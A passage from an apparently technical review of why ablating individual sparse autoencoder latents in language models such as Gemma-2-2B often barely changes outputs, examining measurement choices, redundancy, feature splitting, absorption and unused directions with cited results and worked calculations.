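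Using every token greatly reduces the number of pairs with no predicted effect, but the predictions are still poor. Guo and colleagues also fitted linear probes to each latent's score averaged over the whole prompt. The share of pairs for which the probe predicted no effect fell from 9–53%, depending on the model, to at most 2%. But the gradient estimate was typically only 6–30% as large as the effect these probes predicted.

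Some latents may be inactive even when their concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's decoder direction can match a concept while the encoder never activates the latent for that concept.

### Short vectors

Noël found a fourfold difference in median vector length between the rarest and the most frequent latents. If sensitivity were equal, this difference alone would make the KL of the frequent latents about 17 times larger.

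Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with a group of matched firing frequency from an untrained dictionary of random directions, and the result reversed after accounting for the length of the removed vector. Noël divided the effect of each trained latent by the effect of each random one and took the median of these ratios. With raw KL, the median was 0.683 (95% interval 0.459 to 0.961), so the trained latents seemed to matter less than random directions. With KL divided by the length of the removed vector, it was 1.687 (1.171 to 2.498), so they seemed to matter more. Each result is statistically significant on its own, although the groups contain only 40 and 35 latents.

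Dividing by the length probably corrects too little, because KL grows with the square of the length. Judging by the two ratios, the vectors removed from the trained dictionary were probably roughly 2.5 times shorter than the others. Dividing by the squared length would then give a ratio of about 4.

Whether to divide KL by the length of the ablated vector depends on the question. Raw KL measures what the latent contributes when the model processes ordinary text, and a short vector often contributes little. KL per unit of length measures how strongly the output responds to the latent's direction. A near-null latent with a short vector therefore contributes little on ordinary text even if its KL per unit of length is high, unless the SAE underestimates its activations, as ReLU SAEs tend to.

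The length of the removed vector also leaves much of the variation in effects unexplained. In one example, Guo and colleagues ablated two latents on the prompt "Most people in Lebanon speak". The removed vectors had similar lengths, 18.6 and 15.3. Removing the longer one changed the log-probability of "Arabic" by 0.0003 standard deviations, while removing the shorter one changed it by 0.045, about 150 times as much.

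### Reading the wrong output

Cho and colleagues measured each latent's effect on the logit of the token it responds to. But the latent acts when the model is predicting the next token, and the token after "cat" is rarely "cat". A latent for "cat" may mostly affect the logits of words such as "food", which this measurement would miss.

Their results by depth suggest that this matters most in early layers. In Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, ablating a latent changed the logit of its own token by −0.020 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by −0.262 in the last quarter. With another type of SAE on the same model, the figures were −0.006 and −0.182. They also applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream at later layers to see which token scored highest at each layer. By this measure, ablations in early layers disrupted the rest of the network 4 to 16 times as much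 as ablations in late layers.

Part of that difference arises because the measure sums disruption across all later layers, and an early layer has more of them. Later layers may also correct the disruption before it reaches the output, in which case the latent does have almost no effect on the output. Still, a small change in one late logit is weak evidence that an early latent does nothing.

Researchers can also miss an effect by measuring only at the ablated token. Noël measured the KL at the ablated token and three tokens later, using 300 latents at each of four depths in Gemma-2-2B. The ratio of the later KL to the KL at the ablated token was 0.384 at layer 5, 0.360 at layer 12, 0.078 at layer 19 and 0.021 at layer 24. At layers 5 and 12, the effect on a single later token is more than a third of the effect that researchers usually record, and the sum over all later tokens could be larger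 than the recorded effect.

A signed readout can also hide effects, because rises and falls offset each other. In 46% of Noël's measurements, ablation raised the probability of the model's original top token, which left the median change per latent near zero. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't offset each other.

### Averages over tokens

As in the earlier example of French text, averaging can hide an effect on a few tokens. Cho and colleagues average over all the tokens at which a latent fires. If ablation lowers the logit by 1 at five of 100 such tokens and doesn't change it at the rest, the average change is −0.05. This is smaller in magnitude than their threshold of 0.1, so their near-null group can include such latents. The average is the right measure of how much the model depends on the latent overall, but it understates the effect at those five tokens.

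Estimating a latent's ablation effect as its average activation times the output's average sensitivity to its direction can be wrong in a similar way. Suppose the latent fires on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10, and the sensitivity is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others. The average activation is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1. The true average effect is 1, because the latent fires exactly where the output is sensitive to it. The estimate omits the covariance between activation and sensitivity, which is 0.9.

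Guo and colleagues estimated the covariance and the product of the averages for zero-ablation. In GPT-2, the covariance was larger than the product for 52% of pairs and reversed the sign of the estimate for 26%. The corresponding figures were 34% and 17% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% and 18% in Gemma-2-9B, and 17% and 4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A single unusual token can also dominate an average. Gemma models place a special marker at the start of each text, where the activation is very large and SAEs reconstruct it badly. When Noël included this position, the share of variance that a released Gemma Scope SAE explained fell from 0.863 to −3.5, far worse than predicting a constant. Researchers should exclude this position when they pool effects over tokens, as Guo and colleagues do.

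### The same latent at different tokens

The strongest evidence that the measurement protocol affects results comes from Noël's experiment with twelve SAEs. The usual protocol measures a latent at the token where it fires most strongly. That token depends on the SAE's activations, so two SAEs may select different tokens for the same latent.

Noël trained six TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and six on layer 12 of Gemma-3-1B. Within each model, all six SAEs started from the same random weights so that latent 500, for example, would represent the same thing in each. Noël cites an earlier estimate that SAEs trained from different random seeds share only about 30% of their latents. Of the six, one trained normally, two kept their decoder directions close to the starting values, one used a learning rate ten times lower, one let 41 latents fire per token instead of 82, and one saw the training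 text in a different order.

On 384 sequences of Wikipedia text, a latent's strongest token matched between two of the six SAEs in only 13.9% of cases for Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% for Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random among the tokens where the latent fires would give 3.5% for Gemma-2-2B. Increasing the text from 96 to 1,536 sequences added more candidate tokens, which lowered the match rate from 18.1% to 10.0% for Gemma-2-2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% for Gemma-3-1B.

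To find out how this changes measured effects, Noël split their variance into parts. One part is the interaction between latent and SAE. Suppose latent A has effects of 1 and 2 in two SAEs, and latent B has effects of 3 and 4. The second SAE adds 1 to both, so there is no interaction. If latent B had effects of 3 and 2 instead, the difference between the SAEs would depend on the latent, and researchers would conclude that the SAEs give conflicting estimates of how much each latent matters.

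| Model | Latents | Each SAE at its own strongest tokens | All SAEs at shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The percentages are the interaction's share of the variance. Both columns use the same latents and differ only in the tokens, so most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs came from measuring them at different tokens. The 0.0% means the estimate was too small to distinguish from zero, because the method can return negative variances, which Noël sets to zero.

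Noël had first concluded from the unshared tokens that causal importance isn't a property of the latent at all, but withdrew that stronger claim after this comparison. The method of choosing shared tokens favoured those where all six SAEs fire strongly, which could also have made the interaction look smaller. With a rule that avoids this preference, the interaction was still 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, about half of the original 11.9%.

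The shared-token comparison only covers latents that fire at common tokens in all six SAEs, which excludes almost half of the evaluated latents for Gemma-2-2B and about two thirds for Gemma-3-1B. The excluded latents fire at tokens that overlap less across the SAEs, so the experiment can't show whether sharing tokens would help them. The experiment is also limited to two Gemma models, and its SAEs were trained on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope.

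Latents with the same number also probably do not represent the same thing in all six SAEs. In an SAE with a freely trained decoder, the median cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its starting direction was only 0.231. Some of the disagreement about tokens may therefore come from comparing different latents. Results from released SAEs support this. When Noël matched latents between six Gemma Scope SAEs by decoder direction, the strongest token was the same in both SAEs of a pair 30–48% of the time, and at most 60.2% of the time for latents with almost identical directions. This agreement is much higher than among the six trained SAEs, but a large share of latents were still measured at different tokens.

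The interaction disappears at shared tokens, but this could happen even if some of the matched latents really are different. KL depends on how certain the model is at the token as well as on the latent, so measuring two different latents at the same token would make their effects look more alike. The drop in the interaction shows that the choice of token matters, but is weaker evidence that the SAEs agree about the latents.

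An earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B covered 200 latents, each at six tokens in each of the six SAEs. Differences between tokens of the same latent in the same SAE accounted for 67.4% of the variance, differences between latents for 16.9%, differences between SAEs for 3.2%, and the interaction between latent and SAE for 12.5%. So in this sample the choice of token affected the result more than the choice of latent did.

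This estimate comes from only 96 sequences, and Noël reports that several mechanisms that looked significant on those sequences failed on a corpus four times as large. The estimate also comes from the design with unshared tokens, which is a smaller problem here because comparing tokens of one latent within one SAE requires no matching between SAEs.

Noël also audited five papers that ablate single latents and report the size of the effect, two from Anthropic and one each from Marks and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues. According to the audit, none reports dividing the effect by the length of the removed vector. Only one, from Anthropic, states where it measures the effect, which is at a single hand-picked token. The audit covers only what the papers state, so the researchers may have applied controls they didn't describe.

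This view is also wrong about at least one paper. Cho and colleagues do state that they average over every token where the latent fires, and they compare each latent with a control whose average activation is within a factor of two.

### Zero-ablation and mean-ablation

Guo and colleagues ran their analysis with both kinds of ablation, taking the average for mean-ablation over prompts of the same task. Mean-ablation also edits tokens where a latent is inactive, so the group of latents that are never edited at the final token disappears. But the number of pairs with a negligible effect on the answer hardly changes.

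| Model | Zero-ablation: pairs | Negligible effect | Has an effect, but never fires at the final token | Mean-ablation: pairs | Negligible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 55 | 67 | 229 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 146 | 130 | 456 | 142 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 2 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Total | 756 | 208 | 213 | 733 | 203 |

About 28% of pairs have a negligible effect in each analysis, but they aren't necessarily the same pairs, since the two interventions can give opposite results for one latent. If a latent fires equally strongly at the same place in every prompt of a task, and the reference is its average at that place, mean-ablation changes nothing there, while zero-ablation removes the whole contribution. If a latent is inactive on a prompt, zero-ablation has no effect there, but mean-ablation may have one because it adds the latent where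 it was absent, which is closer to steering than to removal.

Mean-ablation doesn't fix a test on a prompt where the latent was inactive, because any effect then comes from an activation that the prompt didn't produce.

### Small effects at the strongest token

The measurement view explains well why studies disagree. The same latent could appear near-null to Cho and colleagues because it affects a logit they don't record, near-null to Sarkar and Deka because it is inactive at the last token, and influential to Noël, who measures KL where it fires most strongly.

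This view explains Noël's results on the nine Gemma Scope dictionaries less well. Noël measures each latent at tokens where it fires and where the removed vector is close to its longest. KL covers the whole vocabulary, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the right next token to track, and weak firings elsewhere don't dilute it. This removes three of the four causes entirely and much of the fourth, but most latents still have small effects. The effects are highly skewed, and most ablations leave the model's most likely next token unchanged.

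A defender of the measurement view can reply that a latent may not matter most at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël tried to predict how a latent's effect varies between tokens from the token's position in the text, the latent's activation and the rank of that activation. Together, these explained 0.5% of the variation. A latent that looks near-null at the tokens where it fires most strongly could therefore have a large effect at a token where it fires moderately.

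Part of the apparent skew across latents may also be skew across tokens. Suppose the effects are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 2, and Noël's variance shares apply to their logarithms. Only 16.9% of the variance lies between latents, so their typical effects vary with a log standard deviation of $2 \times \sqrt{0.169} \approx 0.82$. The top 1% of latents would then account for about 7% of the total effect, compared with 37% when each latent is measured at a single token. This calculation is rough because the variance shares come from Noël's small SAEs and cover only each latent's strongest tokens. They therefore leave out differences in how often latents fire, which would increase the skew.

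Even if the calculation is right, it concerns how the total effect is divided among latents, not how large the effects are. If every latent had the same tiny effect, there would be no skew, but every latent would be near-null.

The 208 negligible pairs in the analysis by Guo and colleagues are harder to explain by the measurement. Their zero-ablation covers every token but the first, so it doesn't depend on picking the right token. They chose the latents because the activations carried information about the task, and they measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which is a sensible measure of an effect on that task.

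These pairs aren't conclusive, though. The effects are signed averages over prompts, so rises and falls can cancel. They are also gradient estimates. When Guo and colleagues ran the ablations, the gradient's prediction for a single prompt was off by 0.009 to 0.097 standard deviations on average, depending on the model, well above the 0.001 cut-off for a negligible effect. Some of the 208 may therefore have non-negligible effects that the estimate missed. To settle this, researchers would have to ablate each latent at every token where it fires, over enough text to catch the rare ones, and report the whole range of effects along with the average.

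## The view that several latents share the effect

If several latents carry the same content, ablating one of them may barely change the output even though the model relies on that content. On this view, a near-null latent can matter a good deal as part of a group.

People often call this redundancy, but the word covers different arrangements. Several latents may fire together at one token, each supplying part of the effect. They may instead divide a concept into non-overlapping cases, so that at most one fires at any token. A specific latent may also carry a general latent's content at some tokens, where the general latent does not fire. Only some of these arrangements make a latent near-null at the tokens where it fires.

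### Latents that fire together

In the earlier example, "is" has a probability of 0.7. Suppose that five latents fire at the token and each raises the logit of "is" by 0.2. Removing all five lowers the logit by 1.0 and gives a KL of 0.116. Removing one lowers it by 0.2 and gives a KL of about 0.0043, about 27 times smaller.

KL grows roughly with the square of the logit change, so a fifth of the logit change gives about a twenty-fifth of the KL. The exact ratio between the joint KL and a single latent's KL is 27, because the quadratic rule is slightly inaccurate for a change as large as 1.0. A researcher who ablated each of the five latents separately and added up the KL values would get 0.022, about 19% of the joint effect.

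The same latents look more important in the logit readout. The five drops of 0.2 add up to the full 1.0, and each is above the 0.1 threshold that Cho and colleagues use. If ten latents shared the effect equally, each would lower the logit by exactly 0.1, and none would exceed the threshold.

The calculation assumes that later layers respond in proportion to their input, but they often don't. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, use a softmax to set the weight on each token. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token may hardly respond when a fifth of the signal disappears. The logit changes from ablating each latent alone would then also add up to less than the change from ablating them together.

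Across Noël's nine samples, the largest KL was 33 to 464 times the median. For equal sharing alone to explain this gap, about 6 to 22 latents would have to carry the typical latent's content together, assuming that content mattered as much as the strongest latent's. Enough latents fire at each token for this to be possible, but sharing would have to be common among typical latents and rare among the strongest ones.

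The way an SAE is trained affects how likely its latents are to share an effect. A penalty on the summed size of the activations, as in ReLU SAEs, doesn't discourage exact copies, because one latent with an activation of 5 gets the same penalty as five latents with the same direction and an activation of 1 each. JumpReLU SAEs are usually trained with a penalty on the number of firing latents, so the five copies get five times the penalty of the single latent. In a TopK SAE, the copies take up five of the $k$ places, which matters less when $k$ is large.

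Cho and colleagues found a pattern that fits this view in four TopK SAEs at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 18,000 latents but a different number allowed to fire per token. With 25 latents firing per token, ablating a single-token latent changed its token's logit by −0.152 on average. The change was −0.094 with 50 latents, −0.060 with 75 and −0.036 with 100. The effect was about four times smaller with four times as many latents firing, as expected if the latents shared a fixed total effect.

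Three JumpReLU SAEs of the same width at the same layer showed no such trend. Their average changes were −0.041, −0.039 and −0.043 with 14, 26 and 95 latents firing per token, respectively. The TopK trend also concerns group averages. Across individual latents, the rank correlation between effect and sparsity was only 0.077, so the number of firing latents explains very little of the variation between latents.

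The direct test of whether several latents share an effect is to ablate them all at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating nine selected latents together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, but some of the nine may have had more than a negligible effect when ablated alone.

### Splitting into separate cases

Researchers at Anthropic led by Bricken described splitting in 2023. One of their smaller SAEs had a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for the parts that encode plain text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with no latent left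 for punctuation in general.

At a comma, only the comma latent fires, so ablating it has as large an effect there as ablating the undivided latent would. The average effect over the corpus is smaller because the comma latent fires at fewer tokens.

Suppose a concept appears at 100 of 10,000 tokens, and removing its whole contribution gives a KL divergence of 0.116 each time. The table compares three ways a dictionary could represent it, using the numbers from the five-latent example.

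| Arrangement | KL where one latent fires | Total KL over 10,000 tokens, one latent ablated | Sum over all the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0.116 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Five latents for separate cases | 0.116 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Five latents that fire together | 0.0043 | 0.43 | 2.2 |

Splitting can push each latent's average effect over the corpus below a fixed threshold, which may partly explain why the number of influential latents grows slowly with dictionary width. But it can't explain why most of Noël's latents have a small effect even at the token where they fire most strongly. A researcher can tell splitting from co-firing by measuring each latent's effect at the tokens where it fires.

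Chanin and colleagues found a split in a layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. One latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier to recognize the first letter from one latent, then two, and so on. They counted a split when an extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent raised the score sharply for "L" but barely for "N". Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer latents firing per token.

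*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In 21.5% of pairs, the two latents fire at largely separate positions, which the paper calls sharding. In 15.3%, one latent's positions lie largely within the other's. The remaining pairs, about 63%, fit neither description. One latent can supply what ablating another removes only where both fire, so similar decoder directions alone do not show that an ablation effect is small because of sharing.

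The encoders of such pairs can differ even when their decoders are similar. Among pairs with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7, the average encoder similarity was 0.428 for the latents the paper classes as dominant and 0.661 for the rest. Two latents can therefore add similar vectors to the residual stream in response to different inputs.

Splitting also affects which latents researchers select. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, searched Gemma-3-4B-IT for latents involved in how the model represents its default assistant and other characters. They kept latents that fired at the tokens between conversational turns in at least 40% of samples, a permissive cut-off they chose to allow for splitting. A filter that required a latent to fire in nearly every sample would discard the latents of a split concept, even though together they cover all of it.

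### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent stops firing where a more specific one fires, and the specific latent's decoder direction comes to include the general content. Chanin and colleagues showed how this arises in a small artificial example, using activations generated from four perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered one latent per feature. After they restricted feature 1 to occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of the two features' directions.

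The penalty on activations rewards this. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Since "short" always starts with "S", the activation is either $g$ alone or $g + t$. Chanin and colleagues considered a family of SAEs with a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

- The general latent has encoder direction $g - \delta t$ and decoder direction $g$.
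- The "short" latent has encoder direction $t$ and decoder direction $t + \delta g$.

On the word "short", the general latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the "short" latent's is 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)g + (t + \delta g) = g + t$, which is perfect for every $\delta$. But the summed activation is $2 - \delta$, which falls as absorption increases. On other words that start with "S", the summed activation is 1 for every $\delta$.

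In the artificial example, the two features occur together in 5% of activations and the general one occurs alone in 20%. The average summed activation is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. This proof lets the decoder direction of the "short" latent become longer than 1, which makes the reduction look larger. If every decoder direction must have length 1, the "short" latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and the average with full absorption is 0.27, still lower than 0.30. The SAE reaches a lower loss by moving the content of one latent into another.

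On the word "short", zeroing the general latent removes $(1-\delta)g$, and zeroing the "short" latent removes $t + \delta g$. At full absorption ($\delta = 1$), the general latent does not activate, so ablating it has no effect, while ablating the "short" latent also removes the information that the word starts with "S".

Partial absorption can produce near-null latents, although latents that don't fire at all don't count as near-null. When Chanin and colleagues made the strength of feature 0 vary, its latent still fired weakly alongside feature 1. Its activation was 1.00 when feature 0 occurred alone at full strength and 0.22 when feature 1 was also present. If the output is equally sensitive to the latent in both cases, the quadratic rule implies that ablating it would give a KL about 21 times smaller in the second. When the strength of feature 0 fell to 0.75, the latent stopped firing.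 A researcher who ablated the latent only on tokens with both features would find that it fires and has a clear meaning, but that ablating it barely changes the output.

The evidence from a real model comes from the spelling task described earlier. In the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with "S" (F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for them), but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Ablating latent 1085 there had a much larger effect on the spelling readout than ablating any other latent.

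Chanin and colleagues then checked which part of latent 1085 caused the effect. They had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activation vector, to separate tokens that begin with "S" from the others. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large as latent 6510's on other tokens, so it adds about as much along the probe direction. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder vector and ablated what remained, the effect disappeared.

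To measure how common this is, they collected tokens where the probe is right but no first-letter latent fires. They estimated the ablation effect of every latent on each token with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. They counted an absorption if the latent whose ablation hurt the readout most had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly classifies as positive. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer firing latents.

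The authors think that their metric underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents absorb the content together or where the general latent still fires weakly. These cases are the most likely to produce near-null latents. The metric detects single latents with unusually large effects, so a high absorption rate is mainly evidence about which latents have large effects.

The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the final token. Ablating a latent at the original word then has little effect, regardless of what the other latents at that word contain. Analyzing the latents at the ablated token would not find the remaining copy, because it is at another token.

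### Latents as units that change with the dictionary

If a concept's content can move between latents, the size of one latent's effect depends partly on the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs of different sizes learn the same units. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

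Their method, stitching, copies latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If it worsens, the smaller SAE already represents that information, so the combined SAE counts it twice. In GPT-2, latents whose maximum decoder similarity with the smaller SAE's latents was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above 0.7 tended to worsen it.

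Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a similarity of only about 0.3. The larger SAE's other latents overlap with latents in the smaller one, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in as groups and removed the latents they resembled. These swaps usually improved the reconstruction and reduced the number of latents that fired per token.

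Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, which splitting alone would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could represent these with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one needs to fire. A penalty on firing latents favours using the nine combination latents.

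To look for latents that combine simpler parts, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each decoder direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so the original latents contain much that the parts do not capture.

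This evidence partly supports redundancy, because latents with common parts could supply one another's content if they fire together. But ablating a "blue square" latent removes both the colour and the shape, while ablating a "blue" latent removes only the colour. If losing each lowers the logit of "is" by 0.5 in the earlier example, removing one gives a KL of 0.028 and removing both gives 0.116. A larger dictionary can therefore have latents with larger effects at the tokens where they fire.

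Leask and colleagues measured reconstruction and did not ablate latents to see how the output changed. The overlap they found in stitching was also between two separately trained dictionaries. Latents trained together in one dictionary have adjusted to each other, so overlap with another dictionary doesn't establish that a latent is redundant within its own.

### What single-token latents show

Cho and colleagues interpret part of their results as redundancy. They ablated single-token latents at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE family. Two combinations use BatchTopK, a version of TopK that selects the largest scores across a batch of tokens instead of for each token separately.

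For each group of single-token latents, they tested whether ablating the latents lowered their tokens' logits more than ablating controls of similar activation size. The difference was statistically significant in 178 of the 208 layer conditions, after correction for the number of tests.

| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median logit change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
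| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

A statistically significant difference can still be tiny. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the difference was significant at every layer, but the median logit change was about forty times smaller than the 0.1 threshold for damage. If no other logit changed, the KL divergence would be less than one millionth. Most layers can therefore show an effect even though only 13% of the noun latents pass the threshold.

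The controls don't show that unrelated latents are near-null, because Cho and colleagues measured each control only on the token of the single-token latent it was paired with. In Gemma-2-2B, the median change from ablating a control was −0.00006 across 7,878 GemmaScope controls. But ablating a latent for legal language might strongly affect the logits of legal terms even if it barely affects the logit of "cat". The comparison does show that the single-token latents affect their own tokens more than unrelated latents do.

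The last column of the table measures redundancy. Cho and colleagues apply the model's output matrix as before, but at the layer of the ablation, and rank all tokens by the resulting scores. They count a latent as recovered if its token's average rank after the ablation is at most twice its rank before, with a floor of 5 so that small shifts near the top don't matter. The share of latents recovered was 62–71% under GemmaScope for the two Gemma 2 models, 91% for Gemma-3-1B, and 96–98% under LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues conclude that in LlamaScope, other latents compensate for the missing one.

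The recovery measurement uses the vector immediately after the subtraction, before any later layer runs, and doesn't run the encoder again. Despite its name, it therefore doesn't capture any response to the ablation. High recovery means that the token still ranks about as highly as before, based on the rest of the vector. The rest includes the other latents, the constant vector and the reconstruction error, and the measurement doesn't show which of them account for the token's rank.

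Ranks can also stay the same when logits change a lot. If "cat" leads every other token by 5 logits and the ablation lowers it by 1, "cat" still ranks first and the latent counts as recovered. This may be why high recovery doesn't correspond to small effects in the table. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery and by far the largest median effect. DeepSeek-R1-8B has similar recovery with the same SAE family, but its median effect is about 120 times smaller.

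Cho and colleagues used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so differences between these SAE families are also hard to separate from differences between the models. Comparisons within one model are more informative. For 627 pairs of GemmaScope and BatchTopK latents that respond to the same token in the same Gemma model and layer, recovery was nearly the same, at 65.6% and 67.5%. Their effects on the output could still differ greatly. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al", as in "et al.", changed its logit by −0.38 with GemmaScope and by −2.72 with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues suggest that several latents may share the representation of such frequent words, and that how they share it depends on how the SAE was trained.

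A further control gives better evidence of sharing. Cho and colleagues also ablated the latents whose decoder directions were closest to the token's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents the token, excluding single-token latents. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one of these lowered the token's logit by 1.318 on average, compared with 1.908 for the single-token latents. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.035 and 0.475. Several latents therefore seem to carry the same token at the Llama layer, but each still has a large effect, so sharing can make an effect smaller without making it near-null.

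### Running the SAE again after the ablation

One can find out more directly which latents hold the remaining content by running the encoder again on the ablated vector and comparing the activations with the original ones. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Chanin and colleagues do this.

Much of the result follows from the SAE's weights. Let $w_j$ be the encoder direction of latent $j$ and $h_j$ its raw score before the activation rule. The encoder is linear up to that point, so after subtracting $a_i d_i$ the new score is

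$$h_j' = h_j - a_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$$

Ablating one latent raises another's score if the dot product of the ablated latent's decoder direction and the other latent's encoder direction is negative, and lowers it if the dot product is positive. Whether the other latent then fires depends on the activation rule.

Ablating one of several redundant latents does not always make the others more active. Suppose five identical latents each have the decoder direction $d$, of length 1, and the encoder direction $d/5$, with no bias. On the vector $5d$, each has an activation of 1. Ablating one leaves $4d$, and running the encoder again gives all five latents, including the ablated one, an activation of 0.8. The sign of redundancy is that the ablated latent fires again. If a single latent with encoder direction $d$ produced the whole vector, the encoder would give it an activation of zero after ablation.

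Absorption gives a different pattern, which follows from the formulas of Chanin and colleagues with $\delta = 1$. On the word "short", ablating the "short" latent removes $t + g$ and leaves nothing, so no latent takes over. Subtracting only $t$ leaves $g$, and the activation of the general latent, which usually represents $g$, rises from 0 to 1. One could test this in Gemma-2-2B by subtracting only the part of latent 1085 that lies outside the probe direction and checking whether latent 6510 starts to fire on "short".

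Some takeovers can result from the SAE's activation function alone. In the earlier example with raw scores of −1, 0.4, 2 and 5, a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ keeps the latents at 2 and 5. If an ablation reduces the 5 to zero and leaves the other scores unchanged, the latent at 0.4 becomes active, even if it is unrelated to the removed content. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1, that latent stays inactive. The test therefore needs a control, such as subtracting an unrelated vector of the same norm and counting how many latents change.

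An ablated latent that fires again doesn't prove that other latents hold its content either. If a ReLU SAE's penalty has made an activation too small, part of the content was in the reconstruction error from the start, and the encoder picks it up on the second run. To separate the two, a researcher can measure how much of the remaining vector points along $d_i$:

$$x' \cdot d_i = \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i) + b \cdot d_i + e \cdot d_i$$

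The sum is what the other firing latents contribute in that direction, and the last term is what the error contributes. A large sum supports sharing among latents, and a large last term points to the error. Small overlaps between thousands of directions can add up by chance, so researchers also need to compare the sum with what random directions would give. Even a large sum shows only that the content is still in the vector. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to remove the other latents too and run the later layers.

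## The view that the latent records something the model does not use

Ablating a latent also changes the output little if later layers do not respond to the latent's direction. In that case, no other latent has to compensate for its removal. The latent may still be easy to label, since the activations vary with the word or topic it tracks. An SAE can learn such latents because the usual training loss measures how well it reconstructs the activation vector, not how the reconstruction affects the model's output.

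### Why reconstruction favours large directions over useful ones

The effect of a small ablation depends on the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation vector at a token. Subtracting $a_i d_i$ changes the logits by about $-a_i J d_i$. If the entries of $J d_i$ are all near zero, or all equal, the probabilities barely change. The sensitivity $s_i$ from the earlier formula is the variance of these entries, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Along a flat direction, $s_i$ is near zero, so removing even a long vector causes little KL divergence as long as the linear approximation holds.

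The reconstruction loss does not contain $J$. Suppose the activation contains $a$ units of a direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything else in the SAE's dictionary. If a ReLU SAE gives this direction a latent with activation $z$, the loss from it is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The best activation is $z = a - \lambda/2$. Without the latent the loss would be $a^2$, so the latent saves

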